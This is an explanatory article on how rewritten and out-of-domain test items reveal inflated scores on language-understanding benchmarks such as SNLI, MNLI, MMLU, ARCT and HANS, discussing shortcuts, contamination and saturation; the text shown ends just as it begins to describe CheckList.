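# Stress-testing language-understanding benchmarks with rewritten and out-of-domain test items

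## What a benchmark score claims and how it can be too high

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with stated answers, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems by score. In language-understanding benchmarks, each item is a short text with a question, and the score is usually the share of items on which a system gives the stated answer. Stress-testing a benchmark means rewording its items, editing them slightly, or replacing them with text from another source, then checking whether the score stays the same. It often does not, for a variety of reasons.

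### Three kinds of task

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The usual answers are entailment (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (the hypothesis must be false) and neutral (the hypothesis could be true or false). For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", the stated answer is entailment. A hypothesis about puppies chasing a stick would be neutral, and one about pets sitting on a couch would be a contradiction.

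These sentences come from the instructions for the roughly 2,500 online workers who wrote SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs, with photo captions as premises. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*) built its successor, MNLI, because captions leave out much of the language, including most discussion of time, belief and obligation. MNLI applies nearly the same writing task to ten kinds of English, including telephone calls and travel guides.

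In the reading comprehension tasks discussed here, the system gets a passage and a question, and the answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The best-known benchmark is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has more than 100,000 questions on passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the stated answer is "gravity".

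*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The questions come without a passage, so the system has to know the answer or work it out. One accompanying example is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23 and the stated answer 76. Models were still poor at MMLU when it was introduced.

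GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) also come up often in this field. Each combines several language tasks into one evaluation, and SuperGLUE's tasks are harder. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the top models passed human level on GLUE within a year and had essentially reached it on SuperGLUE about a year after its release.

### From a score to a claim about ability

A score of 90% on SNLI means that the system labeled 90% of some 10,000 test pairs correctly. People infer from this that the system can judge entailment and would do about as well on new pairs. A score is inflated when it is higher than the system would get on new, equally hard items that test the same ability.

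The stated answers also limit what a score can show. In SNLI's test set, the stated answer is the majority vote of five annotators, and a single annotator agrees with it 89% of the time. A system that scores 92% therefore matches the majority more often than a single annotator does, which is a narrower claim than saying it is better than people at inference. MMLU's human level is even less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they had them and an educated guess where they did not.

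An average score can also make a model's competence look broader than it is. In 2020, GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, but it scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, where random guessing gives 25%. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found across 19 benchmarks that the overall score tends to overstate general competence when performance varies widely between parts of a test.

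### Why a test split from the same source is lenient

Benchmark builders usually collect a large set of items, set some aside as the test split, and let systems train on the rest. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided their articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. Bowman and colleagues made sure that no caption appeared in more than one split of SNLI. These precautions prevent a system from scoring well by memorizing the test passages or captions, but they don't remove patterns that run through the whole dataset.

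Suppose that many SNLI workers, asked for a sentence that is definitely true, swapped a specific word for a broader one, as "animals" replaces "dogs" in the example they were shown. Then the rule "answer entailment when the hypothesis uses only broad words" will work equally well on the training and test splits, because the same people wrote both under the same instructions. A system that has learned the rule will earn the same points as one that understands the sentences. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

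A system can score well on a benchmark using only surface features. One of the first systems that Bowman and colleagues ran on SNLI compared the lengths of the two sentences, measured their overlap, and noted which words and word pairs occurred in them. It got 78.2% of the test pairs right, while always giving the most common answer gets about 34%. Not every such feature is a shortcut, since overlap between two sentences is real evidence about whether one follows from the other. But the score alone doesn't show whether a system used real evidence or a shortcut. Rewriting the test items to target a suspected shortcut can separate the two cases, as it did for the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a test on everyday arguments.

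MNLI partly addresses this problem by including five of its ten genres only in the development and test sets, so systems are also tested on kinds of text absent from the training set. ESIM, one of the strongest NLI systems of the time, scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. The similar scores don't rule out that a system learned a rule about how people write hypotheses. Workers wrote the hypotheses in much the same way for every genre, so such a rule would also work on the unfamiliar ones.

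A bigger change, training ESIM on MNLI instead of SNLI, lowered its score on SNLI's test set from 86.7% to 60.7%. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tuned on and the data it is tested on. The result doesn't show how much of the 26-point drop came from losing shortcuts and how much came from unfamiliarity with SNLI's photo captions.

### Changing one item

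The pair about the dogs can be edited in two main ways. A meaning-preserving rewrite changes the wording but should leave the stated answer the same. For example, if the premise becomes "A pair of dogs is running across a field", the answer is still entailment. An answer-changing edit is a small change that makes a different answer correct, such as changing the hypothesis to "There are no animals outdoors", which makes the answer contradiction.

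The two rewrites catch different faults. A system that relies on broad words will pass the reworded premise, because the hypothesis still contains "animals" and "outdoors", but it will fail on the negated hypothesis, which keeps those words even though the correct answer is now contradiction. A system that has memorised the original pair may fail on either.

A perturbation family is all the rewrites made by one rule, such as negating the hypothesis. Applying the rule to a thousand pairs gives a stress set. The drop is the score on the original items minus the score on the stress set, in percentage points.

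There is also a practical reason to test models on meaning-preserving rewrites. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* that a benchmark puts each question in one fixed wording, while the people who use a model will ask the same thing in many ways. A model's score on the one wording may therefore overstate how well it answers those users.

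The other main cause of an inflated score is contamination, in which a model sees test items or close copies of them in training and can memorise them. Models have probably seen the dogs pair, since Bowman and colleagues printed it with its label in their paper, but this matters little because the pair was an example for the workers. New items by the same writers would expose a model that had memorised the old ones, but not one that relied on a shortcut based on those writers' habits.

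### What changes with large language models

The systems of 2015 to 2019 typically learned each task from the benchmark's own training split, which anyone could inspect. A large language model learns from an enormous body of text before it is tested on the benchmark, and it can often answer with a few worked examples or none. Hendrycks and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because without a training split a model cannot pick up the spurious cues of one dataset. This is a fair point, but the body of text may contain the test items, and outsiders mostly cannot check.

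*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though new criteria and newly added companies may explain part of the drop. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

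Researchers therefore search public web text as a stand-in for training data. They assume, as *BenchMarker* (2026) explains, that a question found online has probably entered the training data of at least one model. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut each test item into overlapping 50-character strings and counted the item as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings appeared in a given collection. They found 27.7% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions in DCLM-baseline, a public collection of 17 terabytes of web text, and 13.5% in a single web crawl from January 2025.

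Their figure for SQuAD was higher, at 40.1%, but they matched the passages, not the questions. The passages are Wikipedia paragraphs, so we would expect to find them on the web. The MMLU figure is harder to dismiss. MMLU's compilers took their questions from free online sources.

Estimates of contamination depend on the search method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used a web search engine on 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained both overlapping wording and the correct answer word for word. Searches like this miss paraphrases because they look for matching text. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists MMLU questions that only a search tolerant of changed wording could find, so a definition of contamination has to include close copies. These percentages don't measure how much contamination inflates scores, because a model may have retained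 nothing from a question in its training data, or may have been able to answer it correctly anyway.

### How close to the ceiling models are

Current models have nearly saturated these benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the leading models meet or exceed the human baseline on both SuperGLUE and MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists several frontier models above 90% on MMLU and notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score. A missing score is only weak evidence of saturation, because companies may also omit a test for cost or marketing reasons.

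Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with over 12,000 questions and ten options each, are now also bunched near the top. Stanford HAI reports that in early 2026 the top 15 models scored between 87.0% (Grok 4) and 91.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The testing company Artificial Analysis has replaced MMLU-Pro with something harder. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about the change, gives contamination as one possible reason for the high scores.

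Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its observed ceiling and no longer differ by more than the noise. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap. This ratio, *R*, gives an index, *e*^(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more on this index.

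That count depends heavily on how the index handles test size. The index treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had only 100, so that very large tests do not dominate, and this makes the assumed noise ten times larger. With the full test sizes, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band of the index.

Akhtar and colleagues observe that saturation on a valid benchmark means models have mastered the task. But 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had documented quality problems, such as contamination or wrong answers. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, calls saturation on a flawed benchmark the worst case, because it makes people wrongly confident that a question about capability has been settled.

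Inflation matters more when scores are close together. When GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and experts about 90%, a few points of inflation would not have changed anyone's conclusion. With fifteen models within four or five points of each other, the same amount of inflation could account for their entire ranking if it favours some models over others.

### Five things that can produce a drop

A drop on a stress set is evidence that the original score was inflated, but does not prove it. Suppose a system scores 90% on a set of original NLI pairs and 75% on the rewritten ones. Any of the following could explain the 15-point drop.

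1. The rewrite broke a shortcut. The system was going by broad words like "animals", and the new items make that rule fail.
2. The rewrite removed wording that the model had memorised from its training data.
3. The new items are harder. "A brace of canines is traversing a meadow" means much the same as the original premise but calls for a larger vocabulary.
4. Some stated answers are now wrong. If "field" becomes "pitch", the dogs may be in an indoor sports hall, and entailment no longer follows.
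5. The difference is noise. Another sample of items, or a second run of the same model, would have given another number.

Several of these can contribute to the same 15 points, and each needs its own check.

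## Testing one suspected shortcut with one kind of rewrite

The most direct way to check for a shortcut is to pick a rule that might be raising benchmark scores, work out which answers it gives, and then build items that the rule would answer incorrectly but a system with the claimed ability would answer correctly.

The negated hypothesis about the dogs, "There are no animals outdoors", is one such item for testing the rule that broad words mean entailment. A thousand items like it would show whether a system follows the rule.

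The hard part is picking the rule, because a stress set aimed at a rule that no system uses will reveal nothing. An easy way to find candidates is to hide part of each item and check whether a system can still answer correctly.

### Partial-input checks

SNLI's workers did favour broad words. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured which words in a hypothesis go with which answer. "Outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" were among the five words most typical of entailment. Negations such as "nobody" and "no" were associated with contradiction, and added purposes or causes with neutral. They suspect that the dogs example in the workers' instructions primed people, since it contains both "animals" and "outdoors". Length was also associated with the answer, and about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

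To measure the effect of these habits, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can know whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common answer. On SNLI it scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common answer. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the familiar genres and 52.3% on the unfamiliar ones, compared with about 35% for the most common answer. The habits therefore carry over to genres that the classifier never trained on.

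Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten NLI datasets with a stronger classifier. The classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of the datasets, but no better on the other four. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On another of the six, which researchers had converted automatically from a different language task, it scored 86.6% and beat the best published system, which had access to both sentences. The largest gains over guessing were on SNLI and MNLI, for which people had written hypotheses on request.

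*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also score well on NLI data written by language models instead of workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so hypotheses from different models may share patterns that are less common in human-written ones.

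These figures describe datasets and don't prove that a system with access to both sentences ignores the premise. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into Easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. The NLI system ESIM scored 92.6% on SNLI's Easy items and 71.3% on the Hard ones, and two other strong systems showed similar gaps. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the give-away words.

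The gap suggests that ESIM relies on cues in the hypothesis, but its 71.3% accuracy on the Hard items shows that it also uses something else, most likely the premise. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on those items by construction, so a system using exactly the same cues would also score zero. The Hard items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

A system can also legitimately answer from part of an item. Poliak and colleagues point out that a hypothesis may be answerable from world knowledge, which is arguably part of understanding language. A dataset that passes the check may still contain shortcuts, such as the amount of overlap between premise and hypothesis, which a classifier that sees only one of them cannot detect.

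### Partial inputs and newer models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether large language models escape these habits when they answer without training on the benchmark. Their eight models were Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3 32B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-4o and Grok 4.7. In the main test they deleted every noun from the premise and the hypothesis, which leaves many items that people find difficult or impossible to answer. They then calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

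*R* = 100 × (score on the damaged items − chance) / (score on the intact items − chance)

An *R* of 100 means that the damage did not lower the model's accuracy, and an *R* of 0 means that accuracy fell to chance. RoBERTa, an older model that they trained on MNLI for comparison, scored 87.8% on the intact items and had an *R* of 72. Chance is 33.3%, so an *R* of 72 means that RoBERTa still got about 73% of the items right with the nouns removed.

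The seven language models that answered without reasoning first had an *R* between 36 and 70 on MNLI. Their *R* was only 14 to 29 on ANLI, whose writers had to come up with hypotheses that fooled strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, dropped less, from 43 on MNLI to 38 on ANLI, though its figures come from only the first 400 items of each task.

MNLI and ANLI differ in many ways besides their give-away words, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also had two other language models write new items about recent events. Some items followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while others followed instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the answers, 168 MNLI-style items and 148 items without the cues remained. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style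 items than on the others. Deleting small grammatical words such as "not" instead reversed this advantage.

The reversal is better evidence than the hypothesis-only scores because it comes from the models themselves. If a model relies on words like "not", deleting them should reduce its performance most on the items where they reveal the answer, and it did. But the test only shows how models handle damaged sentences. A model may rely on "not" when it has little other information and still use the premise properly when it can.

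### The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

An intact item, rewritten so that the cue points to the wrong answer, avoids that problem. The clearest case is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), a benchmark from 2018. Each item gives a claim and a reason for it, and the system has to choose between two possible warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. If someone argues "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella", the warrant is that getting wet is bad. One item in the test set runs roughly like this:

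- **Claim:** Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- **Reason given for it:** Nobody is forced to search with Google.
- **Correct warrant:** Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- **Wrong warrant:** All other search engines redirect to Google.

Throughout the benchmark, the wrong warrant combined with the same reason supports the opposite claim. For example, if all other search engines redirect to Google, being free to choose another one doesn't let people avoid Google, so Google is a harmful monopoly.

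In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on this task. BERT learns from a large body of text before it trains on examples of a particular task. Over 20 runs with different random starting points, its best score was 77.0% and its median 71.2%. People with no training in the task averaged 79.8%.

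Niven and Kao did not believe it. To choose the right warrant about Google, a system has to know at least that Google is a search engine and how redirection bears on consumer choice. ARCT has only 1,210 training items, and they saw no way for BERT to have acquired that sort of knowledge. So they looked for words in the warrants that gave the answer away, and defined three quantities for any such cue:

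- **Applicability** is the number of items in which the cue appears in one warrant and not in the other.
- **Productivity** is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the cue is the correct one.
- **Coverage** is applicability divided by the total number of items.

Each item has two warrants to choose from, so a cue is useful whenever its productivity is above 50%. The strongest single word was "not". It appeared in just one of the warrants in 64% of items (its coverage), including the item about Google, and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time (its productivity).

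A system that picks the warrant with "not" where it can and guesses otherwise gets 0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 57%. On the test set, where the word's productivity is only 52%, the same rule scores under 52%. "Not" alone therefore cannot explain a score of 77%, but it was a sign that the warrants contained cues. Niven and Kao found many others, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot".

A partial-input check measures the combined effect of all these cues. BERT reached 71.2% in its best run when trained and tested on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason. Nobody can tell which warrant fits an argument without seeing the argument, so that score must come from regularities in how people wrote the warrants.

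Niven and Kao account for the remaining six points, between 71% and 77%, by noting that adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. This sum is less convincing than it looks because it compares the luckiest of 20 runs in each condition, and the two gains may not be additive. Adding either the reason or the claim lowered the median score.

Niven and Kao's rewrite is much stronger evidence. They negated the claim in every item and swapped which warrant counts as correct. The claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason stays the same, and the correct warrant is now "All other search engines redirect to Google". This works because the wrong warrant in each original item supports the opposite claim. Most of the negated claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset, and a native speaker wrote the rest. Niven and Kao combined the original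 and negated items, so every item has a counterpart with the opposite claim and the other warrant correct.

Any rule that uses only the warrants gets exactly half of this mirrored set right. The proof takes two lines:

1. An item and its mirror image contain the same two warrants, so the rule picks the same warrant in both.
2. That warrant is correct in one of them and wrong in the other, so the rule gets exactly one of the two right.

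If the rule gets 71% of the original items right, it gets 29% of their mirror images right, so it averages 50% no matter how subtle it is or how many words it combines. The proof also covers rules that use the reason together with the warrants, because the reason doesn't change either.

BERT, trained on the original items, scored 53.3% on the mirrored set in its best run and 50.5% in its median run, losing almost all of its earlier advantage over chance.

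The proof doesn't cover rules that combine the claim with the warrants, such as "choose the warrant with 'not' if the claim has 'not' in it". When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on negated items, it scored above chance on the mirrored set, and they attributed this to rules of that kind. The mirrored set is therefore a fair test only for a system that hasn't trained on items built the same way.

The other reservation is that a system that follows arguments well but handles negation badly would also do poorly on the negated items. Niven and Kao report no human scores on the mirrored set, which would show how much harder the negated claims are. Their conclusion that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension" is therefore a little stronger than the experiment supports. But BERT scored 71% from the warrants alone, so it could get most of its score without seeing an argument, and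 this makes the negation explanation unconvincing. At the very least, its 77% score was not evidence that it could follow an argument.

### HANS: a shortcut that needs both sentences

A system that looks at both sentences can still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI systems were answering entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule is often right, as when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". But it gives the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail that hypothesis.

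They tested three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken string of its words.
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

The suspicion came from counting examples in MNLI's training set. Among pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for subsequences, and 1,004 and 58 for constituents. Even the 261 pairs are weak counterevidence, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A system could therefore keep the overlap rule and add an exception for negation.

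McCoy and colleagues then built a stress set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), using templates to generate new sentences instead of editing MNLI's. For example, the template "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]" yields pairs like "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". For each rule, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, or 10,000 per rule.

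They also tried to remove other reasons a system might fail. They combined nouns and verbs so that any noun could plausibly do or undergo the action, because a system could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without understanding the premise. For items that depend on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each required construction. HANS has two answers, entailment and non-entailment, and a system's "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

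BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS its results were as follows.

| Rule | Pair on which the rule is wrong | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
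| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Three older systems, including ESIM, did even worse. Of the twelve scores on items where a rule is wrong, nine were below 10%. BERT failed every item that only swaps the subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

### Why a score far below chance says more than a drop

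BERT averaged about 55% over all of HANS. On its own, that figure looks like guessing, and a fall from 84% to that level has many possible explanations. The new sentences might be harder, use unfamiliar vocabulary, or differ too much from the training data. All of these make a system less certain of the answer, and a system that cannot interpret the sentences at all should score near chance.

A system that is only guessing should not score as low as 4% on the non-entailment items. A coin-flipper would get 50% of them right, and a system that picked at random among MNLI's three labels would get 67%, because two of the three count as non-entailment. To get 96% of two-way questions wrong, a system has to respond to something in them that reliably points to the wrong answer. Chance variation is too small to explain the gap. With 5,000 items, a coin-flipper's score has a standard error of 0.7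 points, although the real uncertainty is larger because items from the same template are so similar.

The remaining usual explanations for the drop are a broken shortcut or wrong stated answers. If the items had been marked the wrong way round, a perfect system would score zero. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave a sample of HANS to people. Three linguists who did not know the project averaged 97%, so the stated answers are sound. Online workers averaged 76%, against 92% for the same kind of workers on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder. But the difficulty did not push the workers towards one answer, since they got 75% of entailment items and 77% of non-entailment items right.

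One other explanation remains possible, which is that the systems answer "entailment" to every short, odd sentence. HANS can't distinguish that habit from the overlap rule, because every hypothesis in it consists of words from its premise. Non-entailed pairs with the same vocabulary but little overlap would distinguish them. McCoy and colleagues claim that the systems behave as if they had adopted the rules, which is as much as the evidence supports.

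The same reasoning applies to any stress set in which every item has the same correct answer. A score near zero proves a systematic tendency, but showing what triggers it requires a further comparison.

### How newer models do on HANS

The original result is easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026) reports three runs of BERT with ordinary training, with average scores of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the items where each of the three rules is wrong. The lexical overlap score had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across runs, so a single run is weak evidence for small differences on HANS.

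Larger models trained on MNLI show the same imbalance, though it is less extreme. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports results for two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92% to 93% on MNLI, about eight points above BERT, and over 99% on HANS's entailment items. On the non-entailment items, where overlap is misleading, Llama scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%, both below chance.

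GPT-4o did better without any training on MNLI. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, measured its accuracy at 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS, where their own BERT models averaged 52%. They don't break the 82% down by answer, but half of HANS is entailment, so even if GPT-4o got all of that half right, it must have got at least 63% of the other half right. It therefore isn't applying the overlap rule to every item.

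A second result from Min and colleagues shows that a model's HANS score can rise while its performance on ordinary pairs falls. When they gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the sentence, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the two sentences, so the model answered "non-entailment" more often. This helps on HANS, where the likely mistake is to answer "entailment", but hurts on ordinary pairs.

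There seem to be no published HANS scores for the frontier models of 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis show that several recent models still respond to MNLI's give-away words, but that is a different shortcut. A high HANS score from a new model would also need to be interpreted with some care, because the items and templates have been online since 2019 and may well be in the model's training data.

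### "None of the other answers"

In multiple-choice benchmarks of the language-model period, the obvious suspected shortcut is picking the option the model associates most strongly with the question, perhaps because the two appeared together in its training data. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) removes that option by replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model can still get the item right by ruling out the remaining options, but if it picks a familiar answer it will be wrong.

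They applied the rewrite to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from a Spanish university entrance exam that has never been public. They tested models on both sets in English and Spanish. These are the English results for six of the models.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, rewritten | Drop (points) | Private exam, original | Private exam, rewritten | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
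| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 | 92% | 77% | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 | 87% | 53% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 | 85% | 69% | 16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 48 | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 12 | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% | 57 | 72% | 14% | 58 |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues state their drops as a percentage of the original score. The average drop on MMLU is 57%, or about 36 percentage points. The models' ranking also changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 14 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1-70B on the original MMLU questions and 20 points behind it on the rewritten ones.

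They read the drops as a sign that models recall answers instead of reasoning, and point out that the losses are larger on MMLU, the public test. But memorised items can't explain most of the average drop, because the private exam's questions were never published and scores on it still fell by about 32 points in English, averaged over all the models, nearly as much as on MMLU. Memorised MMLU items may explain some of the difference between the tests for models like GPT-4o, which lost 26 points on MMLU and 16 on the private exam. A looser kind of recall, in which a model picks the option that sounds right for the topic, could still explain most of the average drop.

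GPT-3.5-Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model systematically avoided the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learned from ordinary exams that "none of the others" is rarely correct. If so, the low score reflects a bias against that phrase and is weak evidence of whether the model had memorised anything or could reason about the question.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same replacement in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and kept the 68 that passed a clinician's check. On those 68, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. With so few questions, the confidence intervals are wide. DeepSeek-R1's drop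 of 8.8 points is a net loss of six questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 18.9 points.

The larger experiment may include questions like the 32 that were rejected, because Sánchez Salido and colleagues used an automatic filter that couldn't judge content. It removed only questions whose format didn't suit the rewrite, such as those that already had an "all of the above" option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a bad rewrite from MMLU. The question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind, and the stated answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" is a reasonable choice, but a model that picks it is marked wrong. Medical questions may be unusually prone to this problem because they often ask for the best available course of action, and the share of bad rewrites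 in MMLU is unknown.

A more basic objection is that the new option makes a question harder for anyone, because recognising a correct answer takes less knowledge than ruling out three wrong ones. Tam and colleagues cite a study of students whose average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That drop of about 20 points doesn't show that the students had been reciting memorised answers. The comparison with models is rough because the questions and test-takers were different, but drops on MMLU of 24 points for o3-mini and 26 for GPT-4o don't look remarkable beside the students' drop. The drops of more than 40 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B still look remarkable.

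Tam and colleagues ran their own version on 28 models and added a control. When "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. In the control, the phrase replaced a wrong answer, and scores stayed close to the originals. So models have trouble choosing the phrase when it is correct, but its presence alone doesn't confuse them.

They also trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included "none of the above" as an option. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the phrase was the correct answer, but hardly changed on standard MMLU questions, from 63.2% to 63.6%. The model probably didn't learn much about the 57 subjects. It learned to choose an option it had been avoiding, but it then chose that option a bit too often, and its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when the phrase was a wrong answer. Much of the original drop must therefore have come from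 how the model treated the phrase.

This makes "none of the other answers" a weaker test than the mirrored ARCT items. Negating a claim keeps the task the same and makes the cues appear with both right and wrong answers. Replacing the correct option changes the task, so a drop in score can reflect the suspected shortcut, a tendency to avoid one phrase, the extra work of ruling out every option, and an unknown number of bad items. A human score on the same rewritten questions would help to separate these causes, but neither Sánchez Salido and colleagues nor Bedi and colleagues collected one.

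### What a single perturbation family can settle

BERT's 84% on MNLI doesn't show that it can judge whether one sentence follows from another, because it failed on HANS's short, grammatical pairs about doctors and lawyers, which linguists answer almost perfectly. One perturbation family is enough to reach this conclusion, just as one counterexample is enough to refute a general statement. The conclusion does depend on the stated answers being right and on the new items requiring nothing beyond the claimed ability. HANS comes close to meeting both conditions, while "none of the other answers" is problematic on both.

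A system can fail badly on a stress set even if the shortcut added almost nothing to its benchmark score, so the same failure is very weak evidence of how inflated the 84% is. MNLI's training set has 392,702 pairs, and the 261 that contradict the overlap rule are less than 0.1% of them. If the test set has a similar mix, a system that gets every such pair wrong loses less than a tenth of a point. The 2,158 pairs that support the rule are about 0.5% of the training set, so following the rule strictly could have added only about half a point to BERT's MNLI score. A looser tendency to answer "entailment" when many words overlap may have added more, but HANS doesn't measure that.

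ARCT is unusual because its mirrored set cancels every rule based on the warrants at once, and BERT's lead over chance nearly disappeared on that set. Most perturbation families target one narrow rule and leave the others alone, so the drops they produce can't be added into a total or subtracted from the original score to correct it.

Passing such a test is less informative than failing it, because a pass shows only that the system doesn't depend on one shortcut, at least on items of that form. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT scored close to 100% on HANS once they had added similar items to its training data. They then tested it on long comparisons with high word overlap. For example, it had to judge whether one animal being no nastier than a second means that the second is no nastier than the first. It got 33% of the non-entailed pairs right.

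## Producing the rewrites

HANS came from templates, and the "none of the other answers" questions came from a mechanical swap. Stress sets can be made in several other ways, which differ a lot in cost. The most important difference for interpreting the score is whether the writer, human or machine, can see the tested model's answers. A writer who sees them can keep trying until the model fails, so a low score on those items means something quite different from a low score on items written without seeing the answers.

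### Behavioural tests from templates

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the idea for their method, CheckList, from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. The steps are:

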